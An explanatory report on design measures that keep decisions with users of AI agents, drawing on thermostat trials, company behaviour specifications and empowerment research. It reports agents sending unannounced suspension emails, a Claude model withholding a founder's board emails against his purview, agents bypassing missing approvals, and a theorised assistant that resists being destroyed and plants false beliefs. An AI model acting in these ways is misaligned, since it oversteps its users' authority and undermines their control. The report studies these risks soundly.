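OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both restrict unrequested action. OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent to stay within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. By this standard, an agent may book a flight to save the user's dinner plans only if the user has already agreed that it can spend money on such things.

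Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not substitute a different task for the one the user requested unless the user asks it to. Claude may decline a task, but it should say so rather than deliver a weakened version and pretend it is the full one. The constitution also calls for special caution before destructive actions, on the grounds that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

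The unannounced suspension emails in Yang's experiment were clear failures by these rules, whichever company made the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's record is harder to judge. It withheld all 15 emails to the board instead of altering them, so the founder at least knew what had happened. But under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and whether to sell shares was the founder's decision.

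Training an agent to be more useful can make such rules harder to follow. OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before it launched Dots, which run on the older GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the new model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. If the airline's website rejected the first attempt to rebook the flight to Boston, a persistent agent would keep trying, but it might also be more likely to try to get around a missing approval.

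## Design measures that keep choices with the user

An approval prompt protects a user's choice only right before the system acts, and people can approve without reading it. Other measures apply earlier, while the system is learning what someone wants, or later, after it has acted. Researchers have tried several of these with thermostats, where a bad guess wastes a little money or makes someone uncomfortable for an evening. There is much less evidence for AI agents.

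### "Don't learn from this"

A Californian whose daughter was visiting had no way to tell his Nest thermostat that her visit was temporary. The researchers who interviewed him proposed exception flagging, in which the system keeps learning from ordinary use but ignores the rare actions that the user marks as exceptions. They expected the software to be simple, but thought it would be difficult to decide when to ask users about exceptions. People can't always tell that an occasion is exceptional when they turn the dial. They may recognise it later, but it was unclear when the system should ask them to look back.

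Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, tested a version of the flag in 30 British homes, which had new thermostats for four weeks in early 2015. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p, and each household had a £100 budget and kept whatever it didn't spend. Ten households manually set the temperature they wanted at each price. The other 20 had thermostats that learned these preferences from their adjustments. A "boost" button turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the software learned.

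Households with the two learning designs pressed the button an average of about 7 and 14 times during the month. Participants described using it on cold mornings, as the designers intended, but some also pressed it when heating was cheap. One woman reacted to a price of 5p by saying, "Yes, put the heating on, boost it!" Her thermostat was supposed to learn preferences like this, but the software didn't register them when they were expressed through the button. The team didn't test whether the button made the learned temperatures more accurate.

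The traveller who paid $90 to reach her dinner in Boston could mark the payment as a one-off, so that her AI agent doesn't infer that she will always pay to arrive on time. She could also give the agent a reason or an end date, which she couldn't do with a button. But she would have to remember to do this while thinking about her flight.

### Explanations given in passing

Nest thermostat owners took little interest in how the learning worked until something went wrong. One deleted some unwanted entries from his schedule, found that the thermostat had stopped learning, and thought it was "probably my fault". The researchers who studied these owners proposed explaining the system in small pieces, during tasks people were already doing. Someone who turned the dial to 75°F might see a message that the thermostat would now use 75°F every weekday evening.

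The British trial offers some evidence for this, because its two learning thermostats showed users different amounts of information. With the "direct" design, each press of the plus or minus button updated the learned preferences. The screen showed the resulting temperature and monthly cost, and the user could save or undo the change. The "indirect" design applied the change for an hour and then returned to the learned temperature. Its users were more likely to think, wrongly, that the thermostat was learning the temperatures they wanted at different times of day, when it was learning the temperatures they wanted at different prices. An antiques dealer with the direct design described the learning more accurately than two computer science PhD students with the indirect one.

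With ten households per design, a few unusually attentive people could explain that. The direct design's control was also awkward because the software treated each press as weak evidence, so one woman found she needed about four presses to move the temperature by half a degree.

Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs in how people used them, what they spent or how they responded to prices. Spending varied so much within each group that only a large difference would have been detectable. Everyone interviewed was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices by itself, though one man added that it had to be "very straightforward for me to override".

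An agent could explain its choices to the user, for example by saying that it picked the five o'clock flight because she paid to arrive on time in October. She could then change the flight and also correct what the agent inferred about her preferences. The agent has to give its real reasons, including any fee from the airline, or she will correct the wrong thing.

### Constrained engagement

The third proposal from the Nest interviews is that such a system should require some thought from its owner but strictly limit how much, because a home may come to contain dozens or hundreds of similar devices. The researchers thought the Nest mostly achieved this with its energy history. One owner noticed that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the temperature by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. He accepted being less comfortable because it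 was his "conscious decision".

The weather may have helped him, and the interviews had no comparison group. Owners also lost interest in the display over time. This measure works only if they pay attention to it, and they may do so only while it is new.

An agent could be limited to one message a week with at most five decisions in it. The agent would have to choose which five to include, and if it misjudged what mattered to the user, she might never see a decision she cared about.

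### Suggesting instead of acting

A system can also suggest actions and leave the user to carry them out. In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues studied ThermoCoach, which used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to learn when a house was usually empty. It then emailed the household its current cooling schedule and three alternatives, called High Comfort, Energy Saver and Super Energy Saver. Each alternative came with an estimated saving (5%, 7% or 10%) and a prediction about comfort. People could activate a schedule with one click or edit it first.

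In a 12-week trial in 2014, one group of homes got these suggestions from ThermoCoach, a second programmed their Nest thermostats by hand and a third used the Nest's automatic features. According to the team's earlier paper on the trial, the ThermoCoach homes saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the automatic group. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule. Fifteen homes across the three groups started with one constant temperature. All six that received suggestions added warmer periods to save energy, while the other nine changed nothing. Jim, one of the six, had grown up believing that a constant setting was the most efficient.

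The trial doesn't isolate the effect of asking. ThermoCoach had dedicated sensors to track when people were home, while the Nest learned its schedule from dial turns. ThermoCoach's email also asked users to respond within 48 hours, which no other participants had to do. A system with the same sensors that changed the schedule by itself might have saved as much. But it would have warmed Emma's bedroom, a change she vetoed because she was having hot flashes, and it would have left Laura's rabbits in a house at 87°F.

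Agreeing to a suggestion didn't guarantee that people understood it. Liz accepted a schedule without realising that it included a setting of 83°F. Whenever she saw that number on the thermostat, she turned it down, and she learned only in the final interview that it came from the schedule. Another household chose a schedule and didn't notice that an error had prevented it from starting. Some of the five homes that adopted nothing had considered the options and refused, but two participants said they had been too busy.

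The choice of options also steered people. All three new schedules saved energy, even the one called High Comfort, and nobody received a suggestion to use more cooling. Households made the final decision, but the researchers' goal determined their options. An agent that offers two flights also steers the user by selecting the options, so it should at least include the current arrangement among them, as ThermoCoach did.

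Unprompted suggestions might make users feel less in control. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested this with 28 people browsing a feed of posts that the researchers had filled mostly with two or three subjects. For half of them, an AI model described the feed (for example, as 75% food and fashion) and offered new directions to click on, without being asked. The others had the same model in a chat window, where they had to type first. Felt control averaged 5.14 out of 7 with unprompted suggestions and 4.89 with the chat window, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.51).

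The study found no loss of felt control, but it was too small to rule one out. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about half a point less control to one point more. Users also had some say in whether the AI spoke, because they had to tap a button that appeared after about 20 posts, and the feed changed only once they had picked an option. People who got the AI's opening browsed more subjects (7.4 against 4.1), but the opening came with clickable options, so either could be responsible. Each person used the system once, and both researchers work for Xiaohongshu, the platform that supplied the posts.

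In the preliminary interviews, nine of 12 people preferred an AI that commented after several minutes of browsing. One said that comments after every refresh would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder". These answers support an agent that makes occasional offers, but not one that acts first and explains later.

### Permission by stakes

An agent that only made suggestions would be tiring to use. As a compromise, its permission to act could depend on how serious a mistake would be and how easily the user could reverse it. The agent might look up flights without asking, notify the user when it reserves a seat that it can release without charge, and ask before paying or writing to anyone. OpenAI and xAI already sell agents with roughly these rules. The people who chose countdowns for the experimental house in Germany wanted similar rules, but their preference isn't evidence that such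 rules prevent mistakes.

Theory gives some guidance on how often to ask. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a person who wants a machine to do either A or B, with no going back. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. A machine that obeys the first order achieves 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89. Now suppose it asks for confirmation and starts again if the two answers differ. Both answers are right 81% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time, and the other 18% lead to a fresh start. The value V of this procedure satisfies

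V = 0.99² × (0.81 + 0.18 × V)

which gives V = 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, to 0.958, so the machine should ask once.

Asking a second time works only if the second answer is an independent check. If people always confirm their first answer, as someone with approval fatigue nearly always does, every mistake still goes through, and the value falls to 0.99² × 0.9 = 0.88, which is worse than obeying at once.

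A rule that covers all messages treats a thank-you note the same way as the message in which Muse gave away its user's address. A rule based on each message's content would be better, but the agent would then have to judge the stakes itself, and it may misjudge them in the same cases where it misjudges what the user wants.

### Delay, expiry and review

For moderately important actions, an agent can announce what it is about to do and wait, so that the user can cancel. This only works if she sees the announcement in time. If she checks her phone once an hour and the agent holds an email for ten minutes, she has a one-in-six chance of seeing it before it goes out. Holding it for an hour would ensure that she sees it, but would delay every reply to a client by an hour. The undo button in the British heating trial avoided this problem because people were already looking at the screen, though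 the team didn't measure the button's effect.

A product shouldn't use "undo" for both cancelling a held action and giving a refund or an apology afterwards, because that would mislead people about what they can get back.

Expiry dates can keep a sensible permission from outlasting the situation that prompted it. The traveller who lets her agent rebook delayed flights could limit this to one trip, or to three months. The man with dementia could agree to an automatic stove shut-off that lapses unless he or his carer renews it, although a lapse could leave him unprotected. Thirty permissions that each last 90 days would also produce about 120 renewal requests a year, and many people would probably renew them without reading them. Permissions that end with an event, such as a trip or a house guest's departure, would need fewer requests. Neither the heating trials nor the feed study tested expiry,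 so the case for it rests on reasoning about examples like these.

Periodic review can show users what a system has learned without their noticing. Alan and colleagues suggest a regular notification of what a thermostat has learned, but did not build one. Liz, the user with the unexplained 83°F setting, wanted a more specific message, an email telling her that she kept overriding the schedule and proposing a different one. ThermoCoach's email served as a one-off review by showing each household its existing schedule, and it prompted eight of 13 households to change something. It is unknown whether repeated emails would work as well.

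In a review, an agent might show a user that it declines Friday afternoon meetings because she refused three in October, and let her keep, change or delete that rule. The test suggested earlier, in which she sorts some invitations before seeing the agent's choices, would be stricter because she couldn't pass it by approving everything.

### Training a system to preserve options

These measures put limits on a system trained to do something else. Some researchers would rather train the system to keep people's options open. Their usual measure is empowerment, roughly how much a person's actions can influence what happens next:

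E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the person's next action or series of actions, and S′ is the situation that results. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among their actions, so options count even if nobody uses them. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the action tells us about the result:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the result, measured in bits, and H(S′ | A) is what remains once we know the action.

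For example, a woman might have a switch that turns her heating on or off. If the switch always works and she is equally likely to choose either setting, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the heating will be on before we know her choice and none afterwards, so her empowerment is one bit. If an assistant sets the heating itself and ignores the switch, her empowerment is zero, even if the assistant always chooses what she would have chosen. If the switch works nine times in ten, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. With four dependable options, it would be two bits.

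Measuring choice in bits doesn't require the system to know what the user wants, but it ignores how much each result matters. A choice among 16 ringtones is worth four bits, while the choice to accept or refuse an operation is worth one.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used a simplified version to train a programming assistant. They reasoned that predictable text gives its writer little influence, so the assistant should write that part and stop where a real decision begins. Their method cuts an existing program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely each following piece of text is. It then trains the assistant on the longest stretch of that text whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the first three have a combined probability of 0.81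 and all four have 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a blind comparison, 18 people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, for 15 minutes each, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Its suggestions were fewer (208 per person against 333) and about half as long, and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). This is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops early. The study didn't measure whether programmers made more of the important decisions themselves, and they might have liked the shorter suggestions even if a different training objective had produced them.

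Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could also take actions that a person would predictably take. This has the same problem as other kinds of anticipation, because a person may not want an action even when their past behavior predicts it. For example, a woman who has rebooked five delayed flights may not want the sixth rebooked.

Heitzig and Potham propose a different measure, based on how likely people are to achieve each of many possible goals. It allows for human error, so more options aren't always better. With the setting they favour, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably someone picks what they want. This gives about six options at β = 2 and about two at β = 1.

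The paper is theoretical, and some of the behaviour it predicts is unwelcome. A system with this objective would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because losing it permanently would leave them able to achieve less. A user who wanted to get rid of her assistant for good would therefore usually be unable to. The system might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach more goals.

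### Whose options?

An assistant can increase its user's options by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. They tested the idea in simulated five-by-five grids, where an assistant moved boxes for a user while a bystander tried to reach their own goals. They counted the bystander as harmed if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

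Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment harmed a bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some blocked the bystander's path, and others left the bystander trapped behind a box because freeing them did nothing for the user. Assistants trained to infer and serve the user's goal harmed the bystander more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts, with the highest rate when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three moves.

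The researchers also trained assistants to maximise the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment objective had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. These are toy environments, so the percentages don't predict how often real agents will harm other people. The results do show that training an assistant to protect its user's options doesn't protect those of other people, such as a spouse or colleague.

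### Scoring support for agency

Developers could also test directly how well an assistant supports user agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) put 3,000 simulated requests to 25 AI models. Another model scored the responses, deducting points for specific faults. For example, a response lost seven out of ten points if it gave the answer to a student who had asked only for guidance.

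| Behaviour tested | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes a false statement | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
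| Encouraging learning | Asks for help without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on value manipulation. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones, but Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from around 90% in the 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the next.

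The scores depend on debatable judgements about agency. For example, a model loses points for making a big decision that the user has explicitly asked it to make, although choosing to delegate can itself be an exercise of agency. The 468 people who rated a sample of the answers also disagreed with one another, and the marking model agreed with their average better than individual raters agreed with the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise.

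It also tests single replies in a chat. A version for personal agents would have to run for weeks, let the model act and include a user who changes her mind. It could then count how often the agent respected the change, told her what it had done and let her reverse it.

### Where the heating lessons run out

A thermostat can reasonably act first and learn from the response because users can easily correct it, as Liz did by turning the dial. An agent's mistakes are often harder to reverse, so more of its safeguards have to work before it acts.

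Most of what a thermostat records is routine, so it makes sense for it to learn by default and for people to flag the exceptions. But much of an agent's work involves one-off events, such as a funeral or a dispute with a landlord. If seven requests in ten were one-offs, a careful user would have to press "don't learn from this" seven times so that the agent learned only from the other three. It would be easier to reverse the default, so that the agent learns a lasting preference only when the user tells it to remember one. The agent would then learn more slowly and ask more questions.

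Finally, a heating system has very few possible actions. The British households could set their preferences with four sliders, one for each price band, and a ThermoCoach user could see a whole week's schedule on one page. What a personal agent has learned from a year of its user's email would not fit on one page. She could review a sample, but she would need a way to find the mistakes, and the agent that made them would have difficulty identifying them.
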